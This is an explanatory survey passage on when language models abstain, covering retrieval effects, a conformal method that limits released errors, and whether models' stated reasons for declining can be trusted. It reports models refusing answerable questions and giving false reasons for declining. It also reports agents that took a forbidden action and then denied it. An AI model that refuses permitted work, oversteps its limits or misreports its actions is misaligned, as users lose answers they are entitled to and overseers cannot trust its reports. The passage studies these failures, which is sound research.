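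Language models that can search still need to abstain from some questions, and better search can make them less likely to do so. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests models that retrieve documents before answering questions, some of which are unanswerable. With the default search, GPT-5 mini correctly abstained on 72 percent of the unanswerable questions. When the system also rewrote the queries and reordered the results, accuracy rose from 74.6 to 76.4 percent, but correct abstention fell to 63 percent. A plausible explanation is that passages that look more relevant encourage the model to answer even when none of them contains the answer. Across ten models, correct abstention also fell from 57.4 percent for bare questions to 50.9 percent when each came with a description of a player's situation.

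A system that searches whenever it is uncertain needs another check after the search. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian that separates the possible responses. Before an agent acts, a checkpoint looks for gaps in the instructions, in verification or in authority, then routes the task to clarification, a limited check or another decision maker.

### Limiting errors without a diagnosis

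If a system only has to limit errors among the answers it gives, it doesn't need to know their cause. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, designed a method for organisations that run their own specialised model. Their example is a hospital whose contract allows at most 5 percent of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guidelines. Let $\alpha$ be this limit. The method works as follows:

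1. The model answers each question five times. The system takes the most common answer and uses the level of agreement as its confidence.
2. The automatic check passes or fails that answer.
3. For each of 15 confidence thresholds, the system keeps a running product that starts at 1. When an answer meets the threshold, the system multiplies the product by $1+\lambda\alpha$ if the answer passes and by $1-\lambda(1-\alpha)$ if it fails. Earlier results determine $\lambda$.
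4. When a product exceeds a set limit, the system certifies that threshold. It releases answers that meet the most permissive certified threshold, and abstains if no threshold has qualified.

If the true failure rate at a threshold were $\alpha$ or more, the threshold's product would not grow on average and would rarely reach the limit. With a 5 percent overall chance of false certification, the published formulas require just over 100 consecutive passes for certification when $\alpha$ is 20 percent, and more than 2,000 when $\alpha$ is 5 percent.

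Khosravi and Huo replayed eight benchmarks in medicine, law, finance and other fields as 480 streams of questions, and the failure rate never exceeded the limit. On a set of medical exam questions with a 20 percent limit, the system released 39 percent of its answers. Of those, 11 percent were failures, compared with 31.5 percent of all answers. They also reordered questions to create 16 difficult shifts. The failure rate stayed within the limit in all 16, but in nine of them the system released no answers. Their abstract therefore wrongly describes the method as both safe and "non-refusing" in every case.

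The guarantee allows a margin above $\alpha$ that shrinks as the system releases more answers. It assumes that the relation between confidence and errors doesn't drift too far, and it covers only errors that the automatic check can detect. If the check finishes before release, a hospital can withhold every answer that fails, so the method is mainly useful when checking takes longer.

Low agreement can come from a missing weight, an ambiguous question or a lack of knowledge. The method withholds the answer in all three cases. This limits errors, but someone else has to decide whether to ask, search or stop.

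### Can a model's stated reason guide the response?

A stated reason can carry information that a confidence score lacks. A system can work out how to treat the input and which fact is missing from "I need the dog's weight", but not from 60 percent agreement. A model may also have this information without using it. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed doubts in their written reasoning but still gave definite answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore measures whether models detect a missing condition separately from whether they abstain.

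However, the doubts a model writes in its reasoning don't reliably show that a question is unanswerable. When Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their assessment, they also counted more abstentions on answerable questions. Asking an older model directly didn't help much either. Hou and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's own ratings of whether questions were ambiguous had an AUROC of 0.55, where 0.5 is chance.

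The reason a model gives for abstaining can also be false. On *EarthRecord*'s recognition questions, which did have answers, GPT-6 Astra reported insufficient evidence in 39 percent of attempts, mostly without viewing an image. It declined 25 of these questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly every time. GPT-6 Astra's abstentions may still have reflected real doubt. On questions that needed a map, it was right in 98 percent of the attempts it answered, compared with 76 percent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which abstained much less. But a system that acted on the stated reason would have looked for more evidence when the model only needed to open the images it already had.

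Prompting can make models decline more often without making them better at choosing which questions to decline. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the prompt caused 13 models to decline 272 answerable questions that they had previously attempted. Their earlier answers to these questions had an average F1 score of 0.70, close to the 0.75 for questions they still answered, so the extra refusals removed many good answers.

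Agents' claims about their own actions also need checking. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared what agents reported with records of what they had done. In 2.6 percent of the tasks that called for stopping, the agent took the forbidden action and then claimed it hadn't. In another 17.8 percent, the agent prevented harm by stopping but didn't ask the user anything or give a reason the user could act on.

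Training can reward the right outcome even when the model's explanation is false. Arora, Liu and colleagues' method gives the same reward for any "I don't know", whatever reason precedes it. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also scores the clarification a model gives after refusing, and notes that earlier benchmarks lack the annotations needed to do this.

A system can at least test a specific reason directly. If the model's stated reason is that it can't calculate a dose without the dog's weight, the system can ask for the weight and see whether the model then answers correctly. If the stated reason is that the images are insufficient, the system can check whether the model opened them.
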